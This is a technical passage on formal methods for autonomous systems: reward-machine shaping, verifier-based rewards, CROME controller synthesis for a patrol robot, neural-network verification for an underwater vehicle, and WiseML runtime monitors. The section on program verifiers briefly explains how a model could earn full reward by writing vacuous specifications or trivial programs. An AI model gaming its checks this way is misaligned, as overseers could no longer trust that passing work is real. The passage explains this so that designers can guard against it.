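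A user who does not know T can instead use a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, but the resulting estimate can be very pessimistic. For the robot with p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05, the true recurrence time is about 30,000 steps, but Perez and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 billion.

Such a bound is an assumption about the environment, and the trials cannot confirm it. Suppose an engineer assumes that any action that can fail does so with probability at least 0.001. Then 2,995 trials without a failure are enough to call an action safe with 95% confidence. But if the true failure rate is 0.0001, the action passes this test 74% of the time, and the robot still leaves the safe state eventually. The assumption needs other evidence, such as data on how often a component breaks.

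Another option Yang and colleagues list is for the algorithm to report the error it has achieved instead of guaranteeing one in advance. In the worst case, the reported error is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Speeding up learning without changing the best policy

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task makes learning slow. Until the robot has visited A and then B, every run earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step as in the boat-race example, can help. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potential Φ automatically from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can trigger any event, and use the value of each machine state as its potential.

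For the machine with A, B and the stairwell, and γ = 0.9, the potential is 1 in q₁, because the reward is one step away, and 0.9 in q₀. It is 0 in q₂ and q₃, where the run ends. The rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in q₀ | 0 | −0.09 |
| Reach A (q₀ to q₁) | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in q₁ | 0 | −0.1 |
| Reach B (q₁ to q₂) | 1 | 0 |
| Touch the hazard from q₀ | 0 | −0.9 |
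| Touch the hazard from q₁ | 0 | −1 |

The agent now gets information from its first step. Delay costs a little, and the stairwell costs a lot.

The discounted total of the extra rewards is again γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the final state's term is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. For example, a robot that finishes on the third move earns 0.81 without shaping and −0.09 with it, a difference of Φ(s₀) = 0.9.

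The final term vanishes in a run that never ends if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In a run that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. If the designer mistakenly gave q₃ a potential of 1, driving straight into the stairwell would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, more than the −0.09 for completing the task. The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the agent's return.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also speed up learning by using each step several times. If the robot goes from C1 to C0 before it has visited A, the agent can use the reward machine to work out what that step would have earned in q₁, so it can learn how to reach B before it has found A. With Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy. Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, and it may not converge to an optimal policy overall. In the coffee example,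 it learns to fetch the coffee by the shortest route, even if that makes the whole trip to the office longer.

### Proof checkers and program verifiers as rewards

A proof checker can also provide the reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both described in 2025 papers, learned to prove mathematical statements this way. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each attempted proof, and an accepted proof earns a reward. The impossibility results for "always" and "eventually" do not apply here, because each attempt is finite and gets a verdict in finite time. If a person has written the statement correctly and the checker has no bugs, the agent can earn the reward only with a real proof.

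Verifiers such as Dafny make the same approach possible for programs, but somebody has to specify what the program should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this for every input, so the verifier correctly proves it and the program earns full reward. A real sorting program earns no more and is harder to find, so training does not favor one. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input is not enough, because a program could return a list of zeros. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

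The risk is greater if the model writes the specification as well as the program, because the specification could be vacuous. The model could write a guarantee that is always true, like the grasping robot's requirement that a list's length be at least zero. It could also require an input that cannot exist, in which case Dafny accepts any guarantee.

Designers can look for such weaknesses before training by running the verifier on programs that are obviously wrong. If the verifier accepts a program that always returns an empty list, the specification needs another condition.

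## Behaviour: synthesising controllers for a patrol robot

Even with a correct reward, a learning agent has to find the right policy by trial and error. Reactive synthesis instead builds a controller directly from the formula. CROME ("Contract-based Robotic Mission Specification"), which Mallozzi and Nuzzo presented in 2020, does this for robots whose tasks depend on circumstances such as the time of day. Chapter 5 of Mallozzi's thesis reprints that work, and Chapter 7 extends it, using a robot that patrols five regions.

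By day the robot visits r1 and r2 in turn, and by night r3 and r4. The fifth region, r5, lies between the two pairs, so getting from a day region to a night region takes two moves. The robot's only sensor detects people. It must immediately greet anyone it detects, day or night, and by day it must also register the person at the next step. Mallozzi calls day and night "contexts", meaning conditions that the robot cannot control and that decide which tasks apply. When the context changes, the robot must resume the patrol where it last left off.

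### A game against the environment

In each round of the synthesis game, the environment first decides whether a person appears and whether it is day or night. The controller then chooses the robot's region and actions. The specification is realizable if the controller can always win.

Whether a specification is realizable can depend on the order of moves. "Greet if and only if a person is present" is realizable because the controller senses whether a person is present before it acts. If it had to act first, the specification would be unrealizable, because the controller's action could not depend on whether a person is present.

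The winning strategy is a Mealy machine, a state machine whose output depends on its current state and the current input. The day patrol with greeting needs only two states. In one the robot goes to r1 next, in the other it goes to r2, and in both it greets exactly when the sensor detects someone. The contract for greeting assumes that people keep appearing, but the controller still cannot skip anyone, because it can never establish that no more visitors will come.

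### Consistent but unrealizable

Suppose a designer writes the day and night tasks like this:

G(day → X r1) ∧ G(night → X r3)

The formula is consistent, because both halves hold if the day never ends and the robot waits in r1. It would also be realizable if the robot could jump between any two regions, a point Mallozzi makes with a similar pair. On the actual map, the environment wins by step 2. It chooses day at step 0, so the robot must be in r1 at step 1. It then chooses night, so the robot must be in r3 at step 2, but r3 is two moves from r1.

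A synthesis tool can work backwards to find out whether the controller can win. It first marks every position where the controller has already lost, such as "night, with the robot in r1". It then marks the positions from which the environment can force the game into a marked position, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Here it marks every position, so the controller cannot win from any of them.

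Longer days would not help, because the last step of the day is always followed by the first step of the night. The designer has to ask for less:

G((day ∧ X day) → XX r1) ∧ G((night ∧ X night) → XX r3)

The robot now has to be in r1 only after two consecutive steps of day, and in r3 only after two consecutive steps of night. It can win however often the context changes by going to r1 or r3 when required and to r5 otherwise.

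Traffic rules can have the same defect. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that one Singapore driving handbook advises leaving a metre when passing a parked vehicle, while another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A car can obey both rules on an empty road, but if it has to get past a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane with such a line, it must break one of them.

Assumptions about the context are also easy to get wrong. A designer who wants to say that the day lasts a while might write G(day → X day), but that formula means the day never ends once it begins. CROME also assumes that day and night each return infinitely often. No environment can satisfy both assumptions, so every controller would meet the specification vacuously.

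One of Mallozzi's examples has a different flaw. The thesis illustrates unrealizability with G(day → (X r1 ∧ XX r2)) and a matching formula for r3 and r4 at night. If two steps in a row are day, the first requires the robot to be in r2 at the same moment that the second requires it to be in r1. If it is always either day or night, no run satisfies both formulas, so a consistency check alone would have been enough to reject them.

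### The cost of one large formula

The doubly exponential worst case for LTL synthesis comes from two translations. The tool first turns the formula into an automaton that tracks which obligations are still open, and the number of states can be exponential in the formula's length. This automaton may be nondeterministic, so the right choice of next state can depend on future inputs, which a controller cannot see. Making the automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. For a length of 5, one exponential gives 2⁵ = 32, and two give 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

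Nir Piterman, who later worked on CROME, introduced the cheaper fragment GR(1) with Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar in 2006. The name stands for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has rules for the starting state, rules for what may follow each step, and recurring goals of the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₖ)

If the environment keeps making each a true, the system must keep making each g true. The time to solve such a game grows polynomially with its number of states, but each extra true-or-false variable can double that number, so the time can still be singly exponential in the number of variables.

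Most of the patrol mission fits this form. The visits to r1 and r2 are recurring goals, and the map and the registration rule only relate one step to the next. "Eventually stay in r5 for good", or FG r5, does not fit. CROME uses Strix, a synthesis tool for full LTL, and makes the formulas smaller instead of restricting designers to GR(1).

Chapter 5 of the thesis shows why the size of a mission's formula matters. A robot in an urgent-care clinic has to patrol, welcome patients, hand out medicine and recharge its battery. CROME divided this mission into five scenarios with mutually exclusive contexts. Strix ran out of memory on the formula for the whole mission, but it built a controller for each scenario in between 25 seconds and 16 minutes. However, this version of CROME assumed that the context never changed during a mission, so a robot that started by day could not switch to its night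 controller.

### Pausing one controller and starting another

Chapter 7 removes that restriction. CROME first sorts the patrol robot's four goals by context. The day group contains the day patrol, registration and greeting, and the night group contains the night patrol and greeting. CROME then composes the contracts in each group and uses Strix to build one controller per group. Neither controller has information about whether it is day or night.

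Sorting also adds work, because with L contexts CROME may have to examine 2ᴸ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten contexts, although it discards those that are self-contradictory or break the rules of the map.

Each controller then gets an extra input that switches it on or off. While off, the controller stays in its current state, so if night falls after the robot has visited r1, the day controller continues with r2 the next morning. A designer using a single LTL formula would need additional variables to record the last region visited.

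Separate transition controllers drive the robot between the patrols by the shortest route, for example from r2 through r5 to r4. An orchestrator coordinates the controllers. At nightfall it stops the day controller, starts the right transition controller, waits until the robot arrives, and then starts the night controller.

Mallozzi models the orchestrator as a network of timed automata. Uppaal, the model checker used for the racing-car reward, confirmed that two patrol controllers are never active at once, that the system never deadlocks, and that the right controller eventually starts in every context. A separate proof, which covers any number of contexts, shows that the robot satisfies its mission if each group's specification is realizable, a transition controller exists for every switch, and every context lasts longer than the slowest transition.

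These conditions can hold while the robot achieves very little. If a transition takes two steps and the night lasts three, the robot patrols for one step each night. The proof also assumes that the map is accurate, including that the robot can complete each move in one step. On a real robot, somebody has to make sure that the motors and navigation software can do this.

### 35.6 seconds against 1.6

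To measure the benefit of splitting, Mallozzi also wrote the patrol mission as a single LTL formula and gave it to Strix.

| | One formula | CROME |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis of the patrol controllers | 35.6 s | 0.14 s |
| States | 119 | 5 and 3 |
| Transitions between states | 357 | 10 and 6 |
| Goal analysis | None | 0.54 s |
| All 16 transition controllers | Included | 0.92 s |
| Total time | 35.6 s | 1.60 s |

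The fair comparison is between the total times, which differ by a factor of 22, although the patrol controllers alone took 254 times less time than the single formula. The state counts are not directly comparable, because the single formula's 119 states include the journeys between patrols, while CROME's counts of 5 and 3 exclude the transition controllers and the orchestrator.

The example is small, with five regions, two contexts, one sensor and two actions, and the single formula only approximates the mission. Mallozzi fixed a minimum length for day and night. The formula also has no general way to record the last region visited, which is not a problem here only because each patrol has two regions. To make the formula produce the same behaviour as CROME, Mallozzi looked at CROME's transition controllers and added rules that force the robot straight to r5 and out again. The comparison is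 therefore weak evidence of how the two approaches would scale. The clinic is better evidence, since Strix could not handle the whole mission, but the context never changed there.

Even the 16 transition controllers are more than the robot needs. Eight connect the day regions with the night regions, and the other eight lead to or from r5. Mallozzi notes that sending the robot to r5 at each change would be enough, since r5 borders every other region. A shortest-path algorithm could also replace synthesis for these journeys.

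### Registered seven steps late

In the thesis's example run, the robot sees a person at step 3, by day, and greets them at once. It should register them at step 4, but night falls at that step and CROME pauses the day controller before the robot registers them. The robot registers the person at step 11, when the day controller next runs.

The original goal is

G(person ↔ X register)

This is a safety property, and the run permanently violates it at step 4. The formula allows registration only one step after a sighting, so the late registration violates it again unless another person appeared at step 10.

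Mallozzi's theorem still holds because chapter 7 defines success using a separate trace for each controller, made by joining the steps at which that controller was active. In the day trace, step 11 comes directly after step 3, so the robot does register the person at the "next" step. The mission is satisfied if the day trace meets the day specification, the night trace meets the night specification, and no transition takes too long.

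Transition steps belong to neither trace, so neither specification applies to them. CROME's transition controllers do greet people on the way, but controllers that ignored people would also satisfy the definition. In a worse case, if r5 contained an open stairwell and both specifications banned the robot from r5, a robot that drove through r5 during every dusk and dawn transition would still satisfy both. To prevent this, the designer has to put the ban in the map rules, which always apply.

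Patrol goals do not suffer in this way, provided that the patrols share no regions, because they only require the robot to visit certain places in a certain order and do not forbid detours. The problem affects goals that forbid something or require a reaction. For these, Mallozzi gives rewritten formulas that are supposed to describe what the robot really does. With c for "it is day and the day controller is active", the registration goal becomes

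G((person ∧ c) ↔ X(¬c W (register ∧ c)))

W ("weak until") works like U, except that the second part does not have to happen. The right-hand side therefore means that the robot registers someone the next time the day controller is active.

As printed, this formula also rejects the example run. At step 4 the left-hand side is false, because the day controller is paused. The right-hand side is true, because the controller is next active at step 11 and the robot registers someone then. The two sides must agree at every step, so the formula fails. It works if it applies only while the day controller is active:

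G(c → (person ↔ X(¬c W (register ∧ c))))

### Repairing the requirement or weakening it

Mallozzi does not regard the broken formula as a defect: "This is not a problem as we never required that." This is a fair answer for the patrol. The formula at the root of CROME's goal graph joins the day and night specifications without mentioning day or night. It requires registration around the clock, so a robot that correctly registers nobody at night breaks it too. A controller built from the root formula would not carry out the mission, so replacing that formula corrects a mistake.

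The person at step 3 is a harder case, because the robot saw them during the day. The thesis says the robot must register people promptly and "only during the day", which can be read in two ways.

If registration must happen by day, no controller can always do it at the next step, since someone may appear just before nightfall. The designer then needs a rule for these people. Registering them the next morning is reasonable, but it sets no deadline. CROME assumes a minimum length for each context but no maximum, so the night can last arbitrarily long and the person may leave before it ends.

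If the phrase only means that the robot must register the people it sees by day, it could have done so at step 4. Mallozzi notes that actions, unlike moves, do not depend on where the robot is. A transition controller that can greet people could also complete an outstanding registration. On this reading, the new definition weakens the requirement by dropping a registration the robot could have completed.

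Whoever wants the robot should choose between these readings. CROME's way of pausing controllers causes the delay and so settles the choice for them, and its proof then succeeds. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* describes a more open procedure for missions built from a library of ready-made parts. If the library cannot meet the specification, the method computes the closest approximation it can achieve, then either searches for the missing part or repairs the specification. A designer can at least see that something is missing before agreeing to a change.

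### Later versions and language models

CROME was still a work in progress after the thesis. In *Towards a Framework for Specifying and Realizing Correct–by–Construction Contextual Robotic Missions*, a talk given the following year, one of CROME's developers, Gerardo Schneider (2022), described the framework as "a first proposal" and spoke of "(semi-)formal reasoning". *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuller version and reports the same patrol robot and timings.

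The 2023 version drops the discussion of the root formula and makes the shortened traces part of the problem statement. Even a goal that applies in every context has to hold only after "stitching together" the periods in which it is active. This version states more openly what CROME guarantees, but a reader no longer learns that the robot can break the original formula. Mallozzi and colleagues plan a new logic for missions of this kind, which would presumably let a designer state directly whether a task may wait for its context to return.

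Their registration formula has also changed, apparently by mistake. The English text still requires registration at the next step, but the formula is now G(person ↔ register), which requires it at the same step. The printed day specification also leaves out greeting, although the day group includes it.

Synthesis cannot detect such slips, because both versions of the registration formula are realizable. This matters more now that language models write some of the formulas. The 2026 work on end-to-end abstraction-based control, for example, uses a language model to translate English into LTL and then constructs the controller automatically. The synthesis tool will reject a mistranslated formula if it is unrealizable, but otherwise it returns a controller that provably satisfies the wrong formula.

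Other recent work makes synthesis easier or combines it with learning. The 2026 extension of Pacti computes contracts in GR(1), so designers can break a mission into parts while staying within a fragment of LTL that makes synthesis easier. Methods that learn from LTL goals suit cases where the transition probabilities are unknown. CROME needs no trials because the designer supplies the whole map, which a learning agent would have to discover through trials.

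## Behaviour: verifying an underwater vehicle that uses neural networks

The patrol robot's controller relies on a sensor that reports whether a person is present. An underwater vehicle that follows a pipe along the seabed has no such sensor for the pipe, so a neural network has to work out which pixels in a noisy sonar image show it. Training sets the network's weights from examples, so there are no hand-written rules for an engineer to compare with a requirement.

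*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues, summarises such a case from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The vehicle, a low-cost underwater robot called BlueROV, has to follow a pipe or cable and avoid obstacles, without GPS and in unknown currents. Researchers verified the network that labels the sonar image. They also verified parts of the closed loop, the cycle in which the vehicle's movements change what it senses next, and predicted the vehicle's movements while it was running. The summary gives no network sizes or results, and its only reference for the case is a paper on small unmanned aircraft.

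The details are in separate publications from Vanderbilt University, which worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman. The publications cover a sonar network, a simulated two-metre vehicle and the BlueROV's software, so together they do not form a proof about one vehicle.

### Labelling pixels

*Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes the sonar network, a version of SegNet that labels every pixel in an image, a task called semantic segmentation. The image measures 100 × 512 pixels, so the network assigns 51,200 labels. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, a software package with a simulated sonar, uses four possible labels: seabed, pipeline, other objects such as wrecks, and unknown, which applies to areas such as acoustic shadows.

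Small changes to an image can drastically change a network's output. The property that researchers usually try to prove is therefore local robustness. For one image x and a bound ε, it requires

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x′) = F(x)

F is the network, and the left-hand side means that no pixel of x′ differs from the same pixel of x by more than ε. Too many images satisfy this condition to test them all, so a verifier calculates the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce for these images. It then checks whether any output in the set changes a label.

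### Two neurons by hand

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a tiny network has two pixels as inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The label is "pipe" if y is above 0.3. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, y is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the label is "pipe". To find out whether the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.2, the simplest method works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity from the bounds on the quantities before it:

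| Quantity | Calculated bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| y = h₁ − h₂ | 0 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| (h₁ + h₂) − y, in a later layer | −0.8 to 2.0 | 0 to 1.2 |

The label is robust, because y never falls below 0.4, but the calculated lower bound of 0 is too low to prove it. That bound comes from subtracting the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁, but no image can produce both, because the lowest h₁ needs x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₂ needs x₁ = 0.8. The error also grows from layer to layer, with the calculated range 1.75 times too wide for y and 2.3 times too wide in the later layer.

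Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges tightens the bound. If the verifier splits the range of x₁ in half and checks each half separately, the lower bound on y rises to 0.2. Splitting it into quarters gives 0.3, and splitting it into eighths gives 0.35, which is enough to prove the label. This is much harder for a sonar image, which has thousands of pixels to divide.

Vanderbilt's verification tool, NNV, uses star sets, which keep track of how different quantities depend on the same inputs. Write x₁ as 0.6 + 0.2a and x₂ as 0.4 + 0.2b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. If x₁ is at least x₂, then

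y = (1 + 0.2a + 0.2b) − (0.2 + 0.2a − 0.2b) = 0.8 + 0.4b

The a cancels, so y lies between 0.4 and 1.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and y lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The two cases together give the exact range.

The drawback is that the number of cases can double with every neuron whose sum may be positive or negative. In Johnson's example, a network with three inputs and seven layers of seven neurons has an exact reachable set of 1,250 pieces. That is far below the theoretical maximum of 2⁴⁹, but the network has only 49 hidden neurons.

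### What Vanderbilt proved about the sonar network

The researchers trained the sonar network on synthetic images and analysed it on real sonar data. Johnson reports a proof that no perturbation "of certain size" fools the network on the test images, but doesn't give the size, and the slide includes the remark "I have to be a little vague here". Without the size, an outsider cannot tell whether the proof covers ordinary sonar noise or only changes too small to matter.

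The published figures come from a simpler task, labelling the pixels of images that contain several handwritten digits. NNV took about 20 seconds to analyse a 21-layer network on a 28 × 56 image in which an attacker darkens four pixels. The sonar image has about 33 times as many pixels. In the formula on Johnson's slides, the attacked image is the original plus α times a fixed noise image. A proof for a range of α therefore covers only that noise at different strengths, not every combination of changes to the pixels.

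The bounds can also be extremely small. Johnson's example for VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, limits α to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Even if the noise image spans all 255 levels of brightness, no pixel changes by more than about 0.000005 of a level.

A segmentation network can be robust at some pixels and not at others, so *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability* (2021) measures the percentage of pixels with provably stable labels. NNV calculates tight bounds by solving many small optimisation problems. The paper's relaxed method solves only a chosen share of them, which saves time but gives looser bounds. Networks that have fewer ReLU layers and shrink the image by averaging could be more robust and easier to verify while still being accurate.

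### How large a network is too large?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools that competed on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and got nothing if it ran out of time. α,β-CROWN won and NNV came fifth.

The problems included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG16. VGG16 was in the extended track, which held problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the main track. Its inclusion shows that some tools can load and analyse a network of that size, but not that they can prove robustness for every useful bound. There is no single maximum size, because a tool that can verify a network when a few pixels change may be unable to verify the same network when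 all of them change.

Segmentation makes verification harder because there are so many outputs. According to NNV's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a 128 × 128 image with 11 possible labels produces 180,224 output values, so a full analysis takes an extremely large amount of computation. A 100 × 512 sonar image with four labels would produce 204,800. For larger networks, NNV now also offers a statistical method, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

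### Closing the loop

Stable labels don't guarantee that the vehicle avoids obstacles. *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau et al., 2020) analyses a simulated pipeline-inspection vehicle travelling at about 1.5 metres per second. Its controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The network takes as input the distance to an obstacle and the closest point of approach, and outputs a change of heading and a speed. The vehicle must never come within two metres of the obstacle's centre.

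The full simulator was too complex to analyse, so the researchers replaced three parts of it. A network with 70 hidden neurons took the place of the sonar, another with 50 took the place of the formula that scales the controller's output, and a linear model with eight variables took the place of the vehicle's physics. The analysis then works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of states, in which each variable can differ from its estimated value by 0.0001.
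2. Calculate the vehicle's possible positions and push them through the three networks to get every possible command.
3. Apply the commands to the states, and enclose all the resulting states in a box.
4. Stop if the box overlaps the forbidden zone. Otherwise, repeat for the next second.

The box prevents the number of sets from exploding, but it also contains states that the vehicle cannot reach.

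| Starting situation | Distance from obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path already misses the obstacle | 24 m | Safe, clears the obstacle after 24 s |
| Heading for the obstacle | 49 m | Safe, clears the obstacle after 30 s |
| Heading for the obstacle, close by | 17 m | Inconclusive, the box meets the forbidden zone after 11 s |
| Small early turn is enough | 31 m | Safe, stays at least 12 m away |

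The overlap in the third result may consist only of unreachable states, so it does not prove a collision. The starting set also looks wrong. The appendix gives the first variable's range as −0.0443 to 0.0441, about 440 times as wide as the others. The upper bound is probably just missing a minus sign in print, but if the program used the same numbers, the wide starting set may have caused the overlap.

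The other three results are proofs about the simplified model. In a validation run, the model's path differed from the simulator's by 0.6 metres on average. This is almost a third of the two-metre safety distance, though Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider it small for a two-metre vehicle. The starting sets are also so small that each proof covers little more than a single simulated run. They argue that the results apply wherever the distance and closest point of approach are the same, because the controller uses nothing else, but the vehicle's next movement also depends on the model's eight variables. They do not report how long the computations took.

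The sonar's replacement calculates the distance between the vehicle and the obstacle from their true positions. The analysis therefore leaves out the hardest part, estimating distance from a sonar image, and the proof about SegNet's labels does not cover that step either.

### Predicting the next few seconds

A proof from the design stage also depends on how the vehicle responds to commands, which changes with currents and damaged thrusters. The BlueROV's software therefore repeats a reachability analysis while the vehicle is moving. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, explains the algorithm and tests it on a small model car. The algorithm takes the vehicle's current state and command, assumes that the command stays the same, and calculates boxes that contain every position the vehicle could reach in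 a short time. It can quickly return boxes that are valid but larger than necessary, and it tightens them if it has more time.

The algorithm does not examine the network that chose the command, so the network's size does not matter. On the BlueROV, if the commanded heading could lead to an obstacle or a no-go zone, the software orders an emergency stop and the vehicle rises straight to the surface. The check can only include obstacles the vehicle has detected.

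Unknown currents make the boxes grow. If a current of up to 0.3 metres per second can push the vehicle in any direction, its position ten seconds ahead is uncertain by three metres each way. If measurements narrow the current down to within 0.05 metres per second, the uncertainty shrinks to half a metre. MIT's *Online reachability for uncertain systems* describes a method that estimates disturbances from recent data and includes them in the prediction. The guarantee then depends on the estimate's error bound.

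Vanderbilt University's *Runtime (Online) Verification of Autonomous Systems with Real-Time Reachability* (2021) shows separate predictions for the BlueROV under normal and degraded control. The vehicle uses another neural network to detect thruster faults, and *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) adds a statistical monitor for that network's outputs.

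One of Johnson's demonstrations also allows for an error of 0.025% in each coordinate of the vehicle's estimated position. Taken literally, this is odd, because the size of the allowed error depends on where the map's origin is. The allowed error is one centimetre at a coordinate of 40 metres and half a metre at 2,000 metres.

### No formula for a pipe

Local robustness only compares the network's output for one image with its output for similar images, so a network that labels every pixel "seabed" is perfectly robust even though it never finds a pipe. Researchers therefore report accuracy as well. Johnson's example is a digit classifier that is 99% accurate and 95% robust when each pixel can change by 4/255. But accuracy is measured on a particular set of images, so it doesn't prove that the network will be correct on all the images the vehicle will encounter.

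To prove that the network recognises pipes, a verifier would need a formula that is true of exactly the pixel arrays that show a pipe. Nobody has such a formula, because a pipe can be half buried, lie in an acoustic shadow or look like a ridge of sand. If engineers could write one, they would have little need to train a network. Other networks are easier to specify. Johnson mentions some that estimate how much longer a machine part will last, where one natural requirement is that the estimate decreases over time.

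The bound ε also poorly represents the changes that occur in underwater images. If the vehicle moves slightly and the pipe shifts by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change by the full contrast between pipe and seabed, so the image lies far outside any small ε even though it shows the same pipe. *Robustness Verification of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle-based Plankton Classifier* (Sayed, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise and non-biological artefacts often cause networks to misclassify plankton images. Debris can also change some pixels by more than a small ε.

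Farrell and colleagues call for new specification languages for perception, perhaps based on spatial or probabilistic logic. Such a language could express that a pipe should not vanish between consecutive images, but somebody would still have to define which pixels count as the pipe.

### Specifying the error instead

One way round the problem is a contract that bounds the perception system's error. For example, the system could guarantee that whenever a pipe lies within 20 metres, the estimated distance is correct to within half a metre. Engineers can test this against a pipe whose position they have surveyed, without defining a pipe in pixels. *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania, used a network's output to estimate the distance to a pipeline, which is the kind of quantity such a contract needs. With this contract, the closed-loop analysis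 would give the controller every possible estimate within half a metre of the true distance. The contract does not prove anything about the network, but it states the unproved claim in a form that a test can refute.

Tests can provide probabilistic support for such a contract. In conformal prediction, engineers might measure the distance error on 999 randomly chosen images and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The error on another image from the same source then has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues calculate sets that contain a segmentation network's output with a chosen probability. These methods scale better because they rely on samples of the network's output.

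However, 99% per image is weak protection over a whole mission, because the chance that all of 30 images stay within the bound could be as low as 70%. The remaining 1% may also include the images an attacker would choose. The guarantee no longer applies if the vehicle moves from clear water to a harbour full of debris.

Engineers can reduce that last risk by restricting the vehicle to certain conditions, such as one type of pipe, a sandy seabed and weak currents. Farrell and colleagues note that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within such limits, and regard this as a reasonable engineering choice. The vehicle then has to detect when it leaves those conditions. It can measure its depth directly, but it may have to judge the type of seabed from the same sonar image it uses to find the pipe, so both judgements can go wrong together.

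## Runtime: blocking unsafe actions while an agent learns and acts

Runtime enforcement lets engineers protect a system they cannot fully verify. A monitor, or enforcer, blocks or replaces the system's dangerous actions before they take effect. A safety proof then has to cover only the enforcer and a model of the world, not the neural network that proposes the actions, however large it is.

Blocking unsafe actions matters most during reinforcement learning, because an agent has to try bad actions before it can learn to avoid them. WiseML, which Mallozzi and four co-authors presented in 2019, surrounds a learning agent with runtime monitors. It is chapter 4 of the thesis.

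### Water, doors and lights

The agent moves through a grid of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells, divided by a wall into two rooms. It starts in one room and has to reach a goal cell in the other. It can move forward, turn left or right, wait, or toggle a door or light switch in front of it. A quarter of the free cells contain water, and stepping into water kills the agent and ends the episode. At first the door is closed and the light is off. Until the agent turns the light on, it cannot see the water in the next room.

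At each step, WiseML works as follows:

1. A perception component turns the raw observation into facts, such as "water ahead".
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A "meta-monitor" switches on the monitors that apply in the current situation, and each of them checks the proposed action against its rule.
4. If the action breaks no rule, it goes ahead. Otherwise, WiseML carries out a replacement that the designer has specified, or asks the agent for another action.
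5. WiseML lowers the agent's reward for the attempted violation.

A designer can also set a monitor to change the reward without blocking anything, but in the experiment all the monitors could block. They enforced five rules, based on four patterns from the catalogue by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett and its successors:

| Pattern | Situation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Near water | The agent never steps into water |
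| Universality | Near a light switch | The light is always on |
| Precedence | Near a door | The agent turns on the light before it enters the room |
| Response | Near a light switch | If the light is off, the agent toggles the switch |
| Response | Near a door | If the door is closed, the agent opens it |

The formulas for the two response rules contain "eventually", so no monitor could ever report a violation. WiseML therefore requires the response at the next step. This is reasonable here because an agent in front of a switch or door can always toggle it immediately.

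The water rule depends on the rules about the light. Its monitor can block a step into water only if the perception component detects the water, which it cannot do in a dark room. Without the precedence rule, the agent could walk through the door into a dark room and drown, and the water monitor would not raise an alarm.

The printed formulas are weaker than the English rules. For example, the water rule is written as near_water → G ¬step_into_water. Because the condition is outside the G, it applies only to the first step of the run. An agent that starts away from water satisfies the formula even if it later steps into water. The correct version is G(near_water → ¬step_into_water). The program avoids this mistake because the meta-monitor checks the situation at every step.

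### No deaths, and faster learning

Mallozzi trained the same learning algorithm with and without WiseML in randomly generated grids. Each run was limited to 10,000 steps per grid cell and counted as converged if the agent's success at reaching the goal stabilised within that limit.

| Grid | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | Deaths per run with WiseML | Deaths per run without | Fewer steps with WiseML |
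|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 0 | 4,484 | 46% |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 0 | 8,302 | 39% |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 0 | 5,970 | 42% |
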